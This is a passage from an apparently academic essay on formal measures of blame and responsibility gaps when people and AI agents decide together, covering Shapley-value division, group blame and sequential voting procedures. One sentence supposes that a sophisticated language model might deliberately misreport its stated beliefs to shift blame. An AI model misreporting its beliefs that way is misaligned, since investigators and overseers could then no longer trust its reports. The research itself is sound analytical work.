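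Without such an option, if each of the three reviewers expects the others to approve, all three have a degree of blame of 0, because one objection would have achieved nothing. Yet any two of them could have prevented the loss. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner find the same problem among fishermen who each expect the others to overfish, and call it "somewhat disconcerting". They suggest treating the fishermen as a single party, whose blame would be close to 1, and then dividing that blame among them.

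In another example, though, they accept a degree of blame of 0. Jones votes for Smith, whom the army would have installed anyway. They think Jones has no blame for the outcome if the army was certain to succeed, but they add that nobody could reasonably be certain of that. Similar uncertainty adds little blame in the payment case, where a reviewer who gives each colleague a 1% chance of objecting has a degree of blame of only about 0.02.

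### Two definitions that do not vanish

In 2004, Chockler and Halpern had defined "degree of blame" differently, as a party's degree of responsibility averaged over the situations it considers possible, weighted by how likely it thinks each one is. Suppose ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, knowing that only one rifle has a live bullet but not which one. The marksman with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1, and the others have 0. If each marksman thinks all the rifles are equally likely to have the live bullet, each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

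In the payment case, the officer's approval has a degree of responsibility of 1 if exactly one colleague objects and 1/2 if neither does. If both object, no loss occurs and the degree is 0. Her expected degree is therefore 2p(1 − p) + ½(1 − p)², which is still 1/2 when p is 0.

This measure ignores the cost of acting differently, and Chockler and Halpern did not intend it to settle moral questions. They say President Truman was partly to blame for the deaths at Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but that anyone judging whether the bombing was reprehensible must also consider what else he could have done.

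Beckers (2023), in *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, sets three conditions for moral responsibility: the party controlled its action, the action caused the outcome, and the party believed it could have avoided responsibility by acting differently. For current AI systems, Beckers assumes that the first condition holds whenever the program runs correctly, which sets aside Matthias's worry about control by stipulation. The causal condition is a stricter version of the NESS test. It also requires that some alternative action would not have led to the outcome by the same route. A party meets the condition on beliefs if it thought that some alternative would have done either of these things:

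- made the outcome less likely
- left the outcome equally likely, but made the party less likely to be a cause of it

Beckers differs from Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner on the second possibility. Suppose ten trained marksmen form a firing squad, all with live bullets and each certain that the others will shoot. Holding fire would not make the prisoner any less likely to die, so Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula gives every marksman a degree of blame of 0. Nobody is responsible under a test that Beckers builds from their definitions, a result Beckers calls unacceptable. Under Beckers's own definition, each marksman is responsible because each could have avoided being a cause of the death.

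Another example shows why the probability of the outcome comes first. An assassin thinks there is a 0.6 probability that his colleague will set off a bomb. He flips a second switch, which makes the explosion certain. The bomb is wired so that he has a 0.4 probability of being a cause if he flips the switch and 0.6 if he does not. An earlier definition by the philosophers Braham and van Hees considers only whether a party minimised its chance of being a cause, so it would excuse him.

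Beckers also defines a degree of responsibility, which is δ plus α times the reduction in the party's chance of being a cause, where α is a weight the user chooses. The officer is a cause whenever she approves and the payment goes through, and never when she objects, so her degree is 2p(1 − p) + α(1 − p²). The table compares the three measures without costs and with α set to 0.5.

| Chance that each colleague objects (p) | Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner | Chockler and Halpern | Beckers |
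|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.625 | 0.875 |
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.585 | 0.675 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The bottom-right figure is α, which the user chooses. With α = 1, the figure above it in the first row would be 1.25, so this "degree" is not a probability or a share.

Beckers's answer for p = 0 seems closer to what most people would think of three reviewers who each knowingly approved a bad payment. But Beckers is answering a slightly different question, about responsibility, which Beckers treats as weaker than blame and defines without considering costs. A marksman whose officers would have shot him for disobeying is still responsible under this definition, and excusing him requires something like Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's discount. Psychologists make a similar distinction. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026), which draws on their theories, treats responsibility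 and blame as separate judgments because mitigating facts can reduce blame while responsibility remains.

### What a party was trying to do

None of these measures depends on intention, which Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner define separately. Roughly, a party intends an outcome if it would not have chosen the action had the action made no difference to that outcome. In their example, Louis plants a bomb at the table where his cousin Rufus is having lunch with Sibella, because Rufus stands between him and an inheritance. Louis would still plant the bomb if it could not affect Sibella, but not if it could not affect Rufus, so he intends to kill only Rufus.

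If Louis wants both of them dead, either death is reason enough to plant the bomb, so the rough version wrongly implies that he intends neither. Under the full definition, he intends the smallest set of outcomes that explains his choice, meaning that if he could have all of them without the bomb, some other action would be at least as good for him. By this definition, a reviewer who approved the payment to save time did not intend the loss, because she would have approved it even if the money were certain to be lost anyway.

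*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) defines intention in terms of behaviour, in an attempt to make it testable in AI systems, and applies the definition to language agents and systems trained by reward. Under this definition, a party can intend an outcome only if it can influence the outcome and the outcome affects its utility. But nobody writes down a utility function for a typical language model, so an investigator has to infer one from the model's choices.

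### Whose beliefs count

Calculating blame is fairly easy once the inputs are available, but choosing the probabilities is harder. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner show that the calculation time grows only polynomially with the number of listed situations and actions.

The officer in the calculations above knew about the fault. Suppose instead that she never compared the order with the invoice and believes one order in 1,000 is faulty. With p = 0.5, her blame falls from 0.5 to 0.001 × 0.5 = 0.0005. If we use a party's actual beliefs, the formula rewards ignorance, even when the party could have learned the facts in a minute.

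Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner would sometimes judge a person by the probabilities he should have had instead of the ones he did have. Someone who drinks several bottles of beer and then runs over a pedestrian may have sincerely thought an accident unlikely, but they would not judge him by that estimate. They also would not judge a doctor by his confidence in a drug if he was too lazy to read its warnings. Their formula accepts whichever set of probabilities the analyst chooses.

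The law has judged parties both by what they believed and by what they should have believed. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* suggests that actual beliefs matter for intent, while the beliefs a party should have had may matter more for liability. It adds that some legal theories consider what the party believed after the event. For example, a doctor whose patient has died will think it more likely that the drug was dangerous. *Toward a Unified Security Framework for AI Agents* (2025) draws a similar distinction for AI systems. One of its models of responsibility requires actual knowledge of the facts, and another requires only that the party could reasonably have foreseen the consequences.

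Judging blame by reasonable beliefs works well for the doctor, but less well for the driver. Even a sober and well-informed observer would probably have expected the driver to get home without killing anyone. If the true risk was one in 1,000, his degree of blame for the death is at most 0.001. The formula measures how much he raised the risk, so a small increase produces a low degree of blame even when the possible harm is terrible.

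Judging the officer by reasonable beliefs does not solve the payment case either. It deals with her failure to look, because she should have known about the fault, but her low opinion of her colleagues may be reasonable if they approve everything. If nobody in an office checked anything, each reviewer would still have a good excuse. A duty to compare the documents would avoid this problem, since a reviewer can breach it whatever she expects the others to do.

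### What a language model or a company believes

To apply the formula to firm A's agent, an investigator needs to know how likely the agent thought a fault was and how it expected the other reviewers to vote. The obvious method is to ask the agent. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested whether such answers match what models do. They gave models medical cases and asked for the probability of a diagnosis in one conversation and a decision in another. If the stated probability reflected all the model's information about the diagnosis, also knowing its decision should not have helped predict the true diagnosis.

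In all 16 combinations of model and medical task, the model's decision helped predict the diagnosis even when its stated probabilities were already known. Adding the decision reduced the prediction error by an average of 15% for Llama 4 Scout, the largest reduction, and by about 5% or 6% for GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1. So the stated probabilities were useful but incomplete. Yamin and colleagues also warn that their tests could not rule out deliberate misreporting by a sufficiently sophisticated model, which is a serious limitation if the model's answer will determine its developer's share of the blame.

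Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, asked models 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three fields: kidney disease, the deception game Werewolf and the results of social science experiments. They then tested whether a single number, which they interpreted as the model's degree of belief, could predict answers they had set aside. It predicted them well for the most capable models and much less well for weaker ones. For the best models, one stated probability gave over 90% of the predictive power of the full set of answers.

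In their tests, two models reasoned about the same case several times, stating a probability each time. About half the variation in the answers came from which line of reasoning the model happened to follow. An investigator who questions a fresh copy of firm A's agent after the loss may therefore get a different belief from the one behind the vote. She would do better to start from the original record of the agent's reasoning, if firm A kept one.

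A model's probabilities may also be inconsistent. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) found that larger models more closely followed Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability given new evidence. But *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) found that models still updated inaccurately when they answered without reasoning first. Probabilities collected in separate conversations often broke basic rules of probability, although stronger models were mostly consistent within a single conversation. Since the formula combines several probabilities, the way an investigator collects them could change the result.

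Another approach is to specify what the system should have believed and ignore what it did believe. Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024), in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, did this for a system that looks for pneumonia in chest X-rays. A weak model decides the cases it is confident about and refers the rest to a doctor, simulated in the experiment by a stronger model. Qi and colleagues sorted the errors by whether the simulated doctor would have made them too.

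| Would the "doctor" have made the same error? | Did the AI refer the case? | Errors | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 2 | The doctor |
| Yes | No | 83 | The AI and whoever designed the referral rule |
| No | No | 73 | The AI and whoever designed the referral rule |

The middle row contains 83 of the 158 errors, and referring those cases would have changed nothing. Qi and colleagues still hold the AI and the designer responsible, because they think an AI should always consider that asking a human might help. This standard is defensible for an overconfident machine, but it means that their attribution of responsibility in these cases rests on the standard, not on the causal model. Their overall figure for blame also departs from Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula, because they use the fall in the system's F1 score, a measure of diagnostic accuracy, from 0.896 to 0.831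 instead of a difference in the probability of an error.

People may base blame on the developer's beliefs rather than the AI's. In an experiment in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants on average rated the developer as better able to foresee the harm, and more to blame for it, than either the AI or the human involved. Ratings varied considerably depending on which version of the story participants read.

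A developer is usually a company, though, and the formula needs a single set of probabilities. Suppose one engineer at firm A knows that the agent sometimes skips the comparison with the invoice, and a sales manager knows that customers rely on that comparison. If neither has told the other, no one at firm A knows how dangerous the agent is. An investigator could pool what all the employees knew, but that depends on records the company controls. The investigator could instead ask what a careful company would have found out. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* notes that corporations often hide what they knew, and when, by deleting emails and failing to preserve documents. If courts counted only documented beliefs, companies would have a reason to keep fewer records.

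## Blaming a group and dividing the blame among its members

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggested blaming the fishermen as a single party and then dividing that blame among them, but didn't say how to do either step. *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (Friedenberg and Halpern, 2019) gives a method for each.

In their version of the example, a hundred fishermen live by a lake, and all the fish will die if ten or more of them overfish this year. Each fisherman expects at least ten others to overfish, so he overfishes too, and the fish all die. Each man's degree of blame is close to 0, although together the fishermen plainly killed the fish. We can't say he should have believed something else, since his expectation was correct.

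### What the group could have done

The single-party formula compares what someone did with what else that person could have done. Friedenberg and Halpern compare two epistemic states instead. The first, E₁, gives the probabilities of different events as things stood. The second, E₂, gives the probabilities that some of the parties could have brought about by coordinating, for example by lobbying for a legal cap on catches or installing sensors to monitor each man's catch. For a group G and a bad outcome φ:

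δ(E₁, E₂, φ) = max(0, Pr₁(φ) − Pr₂(φ))

blame(G, E₁, E₂, φ) = δ(E₁, E₂, φ) × [N − max(c(G, E₂) − c(G, E₁), 0)] / N

Here c(G, E) is the cost to G's members of bringing about E, including the expected cost of the actions they would then take. As before, N sets how much costs count. The group's blame is the largest value across every E₂ that it could have reached at a finite cost.

The group's blame depends on whether the fishermen could have coordinated and how hard that would have been, not on whether they would have wanted to. If no two of them spoke the same language, coordinating would have been very hard, and the group's blame would be close to 0. If they could easily have imposed an effective fine, the group's blame would be close to 1. A group is always at least as blameworthy as any smaller group within it, since the smaller group could carry out its plan while the others did nothing.

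The analyst again has to choose whose beliefs and costs to use. A group has no mind of its own, so Friedenberg and Halpern allow the analyst to use either one member's beliefs and costs or those of a reasonable person.

In the payment case, suppose each reviewer is sure that the other two will approve. One reviewer acting alone still has a degree of blame of 0. If two can agree to object at no cost, any pair has a degree of blame of 1, and so do all three together. If it costs a pair $200 to coordinate and N is 1,000, the pair's degree of blame is 1 × (1,000 − 200)/1,000 = 0.8. All three together also have a degree of blame of 0.8, because two of them can object without the third.

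### Three axioms and the formula they force

Friedenberg and Halpern want any division of the group's blame to satisfy three axioms:

- Efficiency: the members' shares add up to the blame of the whole group.
- Symmetry: renaming the members doesn't change anyone's share.
- Strong monotonicity: if a member adds at least as much to the blame of every group in one situation as in another, her share is at least as large in the first situation.

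Peyton Young proved in 1985 that only the Shapley value satisfies all three axioms. One part of the reasoning is that a member who adds nothing to any group must get 0. Strong monotonicity implies that a member's share depends only on what she adds to each group. If she never adds anything, her share must be the same as it would be if nobody added anything, and in that case efficiency and symmetry give everyone 0. Efficiency is the axiom most open to dispute, since some philosophers doubt that a group's blame can always be divided among its members.

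The formula is:

share of j = the sum, over every group G that includes j, of [(g − 1)! × (n − g)! / n!] × [blame(G) − blame(G without j)]

Here, n is the number of parties, g is the number in G, and n! means n × (n − 1) × … × 1. If the parties join one at a time, the fraction is the proportion of all possible orders in which the other members of G join first and j joins next. Mu and Najib used the same rule for the two cars in the snow. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), which applies game theory to teams of language models, still calls this rule the "canonical starting point" for dividing contributions.

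Three reviewers can join the group in six orders, and each reviewer is second in two of them. If coordination is free, the group's blame rises from 0 to 1 when the second reviewer joins, so each gets 2/6 = 1/3. If coordinating a pair costs $200, the group's blame rises by 0.8 and each gets about 0.27. This division closes the gap that the but-for test left among the reviewers.

The fishermen's shares are less satisfying. At least 91 of them would have had to hold back to save the fish. If they could have agreed to this at no cost, the group's blame is about 1, but each man's share is only about 0.01, hardly more than his original figure. Adding the eight careless reviewers from the earlier example likewise cuts each reviewer's share from 1/3 to 1/11, although the total now stays at 1.

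### A committee of seven

Friedenberg and Halpern's fullest example is a seven-member committee voting on a bill everyone thinks should pass. It needs four votes but gets fewer. One member who voted no had thought each of the other six had a 60% chance of voting yes. She also believed that any n members could apply social pressure at a total cost of n × 100, raising everyone's chance of voting yes by 5n percentage points. Changing her own vote would have cost a further 2,000. Given these beliefs and costs, the committee's blame is 0.390 and hers is 0.073.

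A second member had the same beliefs, but changing her vote would have cost only 500. Her share is 0.120, while the committee's blame is still 0.390. The committee's figure doesn't change because its best plan is for all seven to apply pressure and for this member to keep voting no. Smaller groups can't apply as much pressure, so some of them would do better to change her vote as well, and for them the cost of changing it matters.

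A third member thought that pressure would raise everyone's chance by only 3n points. That leaves less the committee could have done, so its blame falls to 0.317, but this member's share is 0.079, higher than the first member's. Friedenberg and Halpern explain that when a group lacks effective alternatives, one member's action may matter more. We can see this by calculating how much each of the two members adds to groups of different sizes. We take N as 5,000, which reproduces the published figures.

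| Colleagues already in the group | Added by the first member (strong pressure) | Added by the third member (weak pressure) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.196 | 0.183 |
| 1 | 0.115 | 0.135 |
| 2 | 0.077 | 0.086 |
| 3 | 0.059 | 0.047 |
| 4 | 0.039 | 0.040 |
| 5 | 0.020 | 0.033 |
| 6 | 0.003 | 0.026 |
| Average (her share) | 0.073 | 0.079 |

If pressure works well, the first member adds only 0.003 by joining last, because her six colleagues can almost guarantee that the bill passes without her. If pressure works badly, there is still a substantial chance that the bill will fail with six colleagues, and the third member can help reduce that chance.

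Each of these shares depends on a different member's beliefs and costs. Shares add up to the group's blame only if the analyst uses the same beliefs and costs for everyone, so an investigator who calculates each member's share from what she says she believed can't expect the shares to add up. Friedenberg and Halpern also assign a share of 0.022 to a member who voted yes, because she too could have put pressure on the others. By the same reasoning, a reviewer who objected to the bad payment but didn't try to persuade anyone else might bear a little of the blame.

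### When parties act again and again

Unlike the committee, which votes once, an AI agent working with a person may make hundreds of choices, each of which changes the situation they face next. *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) studies teams like this. Each party follows a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. The total blame is the difference between the team's best possible expected performance and the expected performance of its actual policies. A subgroup's figure is the improvement its members could have achieved by changing their policies while everyone else kept theirs. These figures replace group blame, but they include neither beliefs nor a separate cost of coordinating.

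Besides efficiency and symmetry, the researchers consider several other properties:

- Validity: the parties' blame never adds up to more than the total loss.
- Rationality: no subgroup gets more blame than the loss it could have avoided by itself.
- Invariance: a party gets no blame if it could not have added to any subgroup's improvement.
- Contribution monotonicity: this is strong monotonicity under another name.
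- Performance monotonicity: a party doesn't get more blame for switching to a policy that serves the team at least as well, given what the others are doing.

They compare the Shapley value with four other methods. Under marginal contribution, each party's blame is the loss it could have avoided by changing only its own policy. Max-efficient rationality assigns as much blame as the rationality property allows. The Banzhaf index resembles the Shapley value but gives every subgroup equal weight. Average participation, their own method, splits each subgroup's avoidable loss equally among the members who matter and averages over the subgroups. The table applies all five methods to the payment case, counting the whole loss as 1.

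| Method | Blame for each reviewer | Total | Properties it can violate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal contribution | 0 | 0 | Validity, efficiency, rationality |
| Max-efficient rationality | 0 | 0 | Efficiency, symmetry, both monotonicity properties |
| Shapley value | 1/3 | 1 | Rationality, performance monotonicity |
| Banzhaf index | 1/2 | 1.5 | Validity, efficiency, rationality, performance monotonicity |
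| Average participation | 0.19 | 0.57 | Rationality, contribution monotonicity, and the full forms of efficiency and performance monotonicity |

Rationality brings back the responsibility gap. No reviewer could have saved anything alone, so any method with this property must assign each of them zero blame.

Triantafyllou and colleagues proved that no method can combine efficiency, symmetry, invariance and performance monotonicity. An invented example shows how the Shapley value violates performance monotonicity. A clerk works with an AI agent and can trust its work or spend time checking it. The table shows the value of what they produce together.

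| | The AI agent is careless | The AI agent is careful |
|---|---|---|
| The clerk trusts it | 0 | 10 |
| The clerk checks it | 4 | 5 |

Suppose the agent is careless. If the clerk trusts it, her Shapley share of the blame is 2, half of the 4 she could have added by checking. If she checks it, the team does better, and she could do nothing more to help a careless agent. But checking would have held back a careful agent by 5, and her Shapley share is half of that. Checking therefore raises her blame from 2 to 2.5, even though it was the sensible choice. Checking lowers her blame from 4 to 0 under marginal contribution, and from 3 to 1 under average participation.

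The same problem appeared in a simulation where one party steered a figure across a grid and another could override its moves but was penalized for doing so. The second party planned its overrides using an estimate of how reliable the first was. It received the least blame when this estimate was correct under marginal contribution and average participation, but not under the Shapley value or the Banzhaf index. Under those two, a party that cared only about avoiding blame would have had a reason to plan with a false estimate.

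In another simulation, four parties each chose between an upper and a lower path, and the team was rewarded if enough of them took the lower one. All four took the upper path. The Shapley value divided the whole loss among them no matter how many were needed on the lower path. Marginal contribution assigned more than the whole loss when one was enough and nothing when two were needed. Average participation never assigned more than the whole loss, but it assigned less in total as more parties were needed.

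An investigator usually has to estimate the parties' policies from records, and a bad estimate could blame the wrong party. The 2021 paper therefore adds a property called Blackstone consistency, which requires that uncertainty about the policies never increase anyone's blame. It is named after the jurist William Blackstone, who thought it better to let ten guilty people escape than to make one innocent person suffer. One way to satisfy the property is to calculate a party's blame under every policy that fits the evidence and use the lowest figure. In the simulations, relying on a single best estimate typically gave a party too much blame, and the excess grew with the uncertainty. Using the lowest figure never gave a party too much blame, but it left more of the loss unassigned.

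The researchers conclude that no method is best for every purpose. The Shapley value seems a reasonable choice for dividing a loss that has already happened, because its shares add up to the whole loss. It is a worse choice for a rule that parties know about in advance, because they may change their behaviour to suit it. Qi, Schölkopf and Jin object that such methods ignore what each party should have known. The objection is fair here, because the clerk could be blamed for not following the best policy even if she had no way to discover it.

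### Blame for one course of events

Expected performance also doesn't show who lost a particular $900,000. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (Baier, Funke and Majumdar, 2021) instead uses a tree of possible moves, as Naumov and Tao do, and marks which points a party can't tell apart. Under this account, a group is responsible for an outcome if the group could have prevented it and no smaller part of the group could have.

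"Could have prevented it" has two meanings when applied to past events. In the strategic version, the group must at some point have been able to guarantee prevention, given what it knew. In the causal version, a different strategy by the group would have prevented the outcome, given the strategies the others were actually following. In both versions, a group's value is 1 if it contains a responsible group and 0 otherwise, and the Shapley value divides the total.

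If all three reviewers approve without seeing one another's votes, both versions give each reviewer 1/3 of the blame. The versions differ if firm B's agent objects but the payment still goes through because the other two approve.

| Version | Firm A's agent (approved) | Firm B's agent (objected) | Firm C's officer (approved) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic, secret votes | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Strategic, officer votes last and sees the others | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 |
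| Causal, secret votes | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |

The strategic version reasonably gives the officer more responsibility when she knows her vote will be decisive. But it also gives a share to the agent that objected, because that agent and a colleague could together have guaranteed a stop. The causal version seems better for a loss that has already happened.

The causal version can also account for how parties respond to one another. Baier and colleagues imagine three accident victims who each need a helper, and four bystanders who arrive in turn. The first helps and the others do not, but the fourth would have helped if the third had. The third could therefore have saved all three victims by helping, and gets 2/3 of the responsibility. The second and fourth could have saved them only if both had helped, and get 1/6 each.

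Since only parties can belong to a group, an analyst can't change the result by freezing a physical detail such as whether Billy's rock hit the bottle. Baier and colleagues hold Suzy and Billy equally responsible, and compare them to two assassins who shoot the same person at the same time. Adding a variable for the officer's unopened vote, as firm C's lawyers wanted to do to clear her, would likewise leave her share at 1/3. Without random events, all the shares are 0 only if the whole group could not have prevented the outcome or could not have brought it about.

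*Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) adapts the idea of actual causes to parties who see only part of the situation. Under its definition, an action can be part of a cause only if the party would still have had the same information when choosing it. The paper also prevents a party from lowering its degree of responsibility by making more mistakes that would all need correcting. In simulations of the card game Goofspiel, Halpern's definition often broke the paper's requirements. Correcting for this changed the players' degrees of responsibility, and the largest total change ranged from 50% to 112%, depending on the method.

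An early action can also do harm through the later decisions of other people and AI systems. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) simulates a clinician and an AI system treating a patient with sepsis. In one failed treatment, the clinician accepted the AI's recommendation of mechanical ventilation at step 10. If the clinician had given vasopressor drugs instead, the treatment would have had an 82% chance of success. The researchers attribute 54.4% of this effect to changes in the patient's condition and 45.6% to how the clinician and the AI would have acted afterwards. They use the Shapley value to divide the second part between the clinician and the AI.

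This partly answers the objection about knowledge. A clinician who had never worked with this version of the AI might be expected to predict the effect on the patient but not the AI's later recommendations. Removing the AI's part leaves the clinician with 73.5% of the blame for the action. The split depends on assumptions about chance events, which the researchers acknowledge are often false in practice.

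### Where the costs come from

Friedenberg and Halpern's formula depends heavily on the cost of coordination, but they don't say how to determine that cost. They think a full model of how people might persuade, monitor or regulate one another could be impossible to build, so they assign a cost directly to each state the group could have reached. In the payment case, the group's blame can be anywhere between 0 and 1, depending on the cost assigned.

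Some of the costs are easier to find when the parties are AI agents. *Dynamic Coalition Formation and Communication Pricing in Skill-Based Agentic AI Systems* (2026) subtracts the cost of running each agent before dividing the credit for a task, so that an expensive agent doesn't get full credit for good work. An investigator could similarly look up the price of a message between two agents, but persuading a tired officer to look at an order again has no such price.

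Costs can also differ between pairs. Suppose N is 1,000, the two AI agents can exchange messages for free, and bringing the officer into any plan costs $400. The two agents together have a degree of blame of 1, and either agent paired with the officer has 0.6. Each agent's share is then 0.4, and the officer's is 0.2.

Now suppose firm A had blocked its agent from communicating. Only firm B's agent and the officer could then have coordinated, and if they could have done so for free, each gets 1/2 and firm A's agent gets 0. Firm A has escaped blame by making its agent impossible to reach. It may have had a good reason, since reviewers who confer are no longer independent checks. But an investigator should at least count the decision to block messages among the things the group could have changed. Even if the reviewers hadn't talked, the payment would have stopped if each firm had told its reviewer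 to compare every order with the invoice.

### Too many subgroups

A group of n parties has 2^n subgroups, counting the empty one, so 20 parties have 1,048,576. The hundred fishermen have far more, but they are interchangeable, so a program only needs to consider the size of each subgroup. This shortcut doesn't work when the members differ. Baier and colleagues show that a program can check in polynomial time whether a given group is responsible. Calculating a party's exact share, however, is in #P, a class of problems about counting solutions, some of which are thought to be very hard.

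The usual remedy is sampling. *MACIE* (2025), a method for explaining the collective behaviour of AI agents, estimates Shapley values from randomly chosen subgroups. Another option is to sample random orders of the parties. If blame lies between 0 and 1 and nobody's contribution is negative, about 18,500 orders are enough to estimate one party's share to within 0.01 with 95% confidence, however many parties there are. An error of 0.01 is acceptable for a reviewer whose share is 1/3, but it is as large as the entire share of a fisherman whose share is 0.01. Estimating the fisherman's share to within a tenth of its value would take about 38,000 orders.

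These numbers are manageable if a program can work out each subgroup's blame instantly, but with language models, each calculation may require a new simulation. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025) proposes replaying a task's record up to the first turn of an agent missing from the subgroup. After that, the agents in the subgroup write new messages, and a baseline such as doing nothing replaces the missing agent's output. If each replay took a minute, replaying every possible subgroup of a 20-agent group would take about two years. Sampling 18,500 orders for one agent, with two replays each, would take about 26 days.

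The choice of baseline also matters. If the simulation replaced firm A's agent with one that does nothing, the replacement would not object, so the payment would still go through. To measure the blame of firm A's agent, the simulation has to replace it with one that does its job, and somebody has to decide how well a careful agent would have done that job.

Like random sampling, a selective search can save time. Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2023), in *Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs*, designed a search for degrees of responsibility that concentrates on promising changes to the parties' actions. They tested it on a version of the card game Euchre with ten cards per player. With full knowledge of the chance events in each game, the search found the exact degrees within 420,000 simulated steps, whereas an exhaustive search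 could take more than 10 billion. When the program had to infer those events from the players' moves, its answers were often wrong, even with enough steps to solve most of the games it had inferred. Triantafyllou and Radanovic conclude that such errors can be unavoidable, even with unlimited computing power, if the record contains too little information about what happened.

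## Checking a decision procedure for gaps before it is used

Most of the calculations so far start from a harm that has already happened. An organisation that is still designing its approval process can instead check whether the process could ever end with nobody responsible. Counterfactual responsibility suits this check because its basic form depends only on who can do what and when, not on anyone's beliefs, costs or intentions.

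### Working backwards through the tree

Naumov and Tao's method works backwards through a tree of decisions in which each ending has one of two results, such as "launch" or "no launch". For each party and each result, a program finds all the points from which that party can force that result:

1. Mark every ending that has the result.
2. Mark a decision point if the party has an action there that leads to a marked point whatever the others do.
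3. Repeat step 2 until there is nothing left to mark.

A party is responsible for an ending if, at some point on the path to it, that party could have forced the opposite result. A procedure is gap-free if every ending has at least one responsible party.

For the missile launch rule, the program starts with "no launch" and marks the two endings where the missiles stay in their silos. It then marks the officers' decision point for both officers, and the President's for all three parties, because an officer can still prevent a launch whatever the President does. For "launch", the program marks no decision points.

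| Decision point | Who can force "no launch" | Who can force "launch" |
|---|---|---|
| The President gives or withholds the order | The President and both officers | Nobody |
| The officers turn their keys or don't | Both officers | Nobody |

These marks produce the diffusion and the gap already described.

The three reviewers vote in secret, so their tree has a single decision point with eight possible combinations of votes. No reviewer alone can guarantee either result, so the program marks only endings. All eight endings are gaps, including the four in which the payment stops.

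### Voting in order

Having people decide one after another, with each seeing the earlier decisions, can close a responsibility gap, but who is responsible can depend on the order. *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) gives the example of a team of one woman and two men who will be disqualified from a salsa competition unless the woman and at least one man wear the same colour. Each dancer has costumes in three colours. If they choose independently, nobody can guarantee a match, so nobody is responsible for a disqualification. If the woman chooses first, either man can match her, so both men are responsible. If she chooses last, she can match either man, and she alone is responsible.

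Putting decisions in order can shrink a gap but never enlarge it, because anyone who could guarantee safety without knowing the others' choices can still do so. For the same reason, ordering decisions can't remove an existing diffusion of responsibility. In *Higher-Order Responsibility*, Jiang and Naumov (2025) point out that "give way" signs and priority rules at junctions put drivers' decisions in order, so that a particular driver is responsible for a crash.

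Suppose the reviewers now vote openly, with firm A's agent first, firm B's agent second and the officer last. The table lists the four ways the bad payment can still go through.

| Firm A's agent | Firm B's agent | Firm C's officer | Who is responsible for the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves | Approves | Approves | Nobody |
| Approves | Approves | Objects | Nobody |
| Approves | Objects | Approves | The officer |
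| Objects | Approves | Approves | Firm B's agent and the officer |

The gap has shrunk from four losing combinations to two, but it still includes the case in which everyone approves. In that case, firm A's agent could not have stopped the payment alone. Once it had approved, stopping the payment required objections from both of the others, so firm B's agent could not have stopped it alone either. By the officer's turn, the payment already had the two approvals it needed, so the officer could not stop it.

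Sometimes changing the order in which people decide doesn't close the gap. In many US states, a prisoner facing execution needs the support of both a clemency board and the governor. If the board refuses to support an innocent prisoner, it can say that the governor might have refused anyway, and the governor can say that the board had already settled the matter. If the governor decided first, each could use the other's excuse.

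### Why a gap-free procedure needs a dictator

Naumov and Tao call a party a dictator at a decision point if that party can force either result from there. A procedure is an elected dictatorship if every possible course of events passes through a point where some party is a dictator, though not necessarily the same party each time. The main theorem in *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* is that, when everyone knows all the earlier moves, a procedure is gap-free if and only if it is an elected dictatorship.

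One direction is easy, because anyone who could have forced either result could have forced the opposite of what happened and is therefore responsible.

For the other direction, suppose a procedure is gap-free, and consider the earliest point on any path at which somebody can force a result. Suppose Dana can force Yes there but not No. Then the procedure could end in Yes with Dana able to force Yes at every step from that point on, but never No. Nobody else could force No during those steps, because Dana could force Yes, and nobody could force anything earlier. So nobody would be responsible for this Yes, which contradicts the assumption that the procedure is gap-free. Dana must therefore be able to force No at that earliest point as well, which makes her a dictator.

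Naumov and Tao illustrate the theorem with two procedures. In the first, a miniature US Senate, two senators vote by paper ballot and the Vice President breaks ties. The Vice President is a dictator when the senators disagree, but there is a gap when they agree, so having a dictator on only some paths is not enough to make a procedure gap-free. In the second, a dean can decide a question herself or pass it to a committee of three, which votes by secret ballot. This procedure is gap-free because the dean is a dictator at the start. She remains responsible for whatever the committee decides, and its members are never responsible.

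The theorem is less restrictive than it sounds, because it applies only if someone must be responsible whichever result occurs. A designer may care only about harmful results, as Jiang and Naumov do. If a single objection could stop the payment, each reviewer would be responsible for any loss, and none would be a dictator, because none could force the payment through. But there would be a gap whenever a payment was blocked, even for a valid invoice, because no reviewer could have guaranteed its approval. A firm might reasonably accept this, since it can submit a blocked payment again but may never recover a stolen one.

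The theorem also fails when there are more than two possible results. Suppose a payment can be approved, rejected or held for a day. The officer rules out one option, and an AI agent chooses between the other two. The officer is responsible for every result because she could have ruled it out, so the procedure has no gaps. Yet neither of them is a dictator, since the officer can't guarantee any result and the agent can't obtain the option she ruled out.

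### Diffusion leads to the same place

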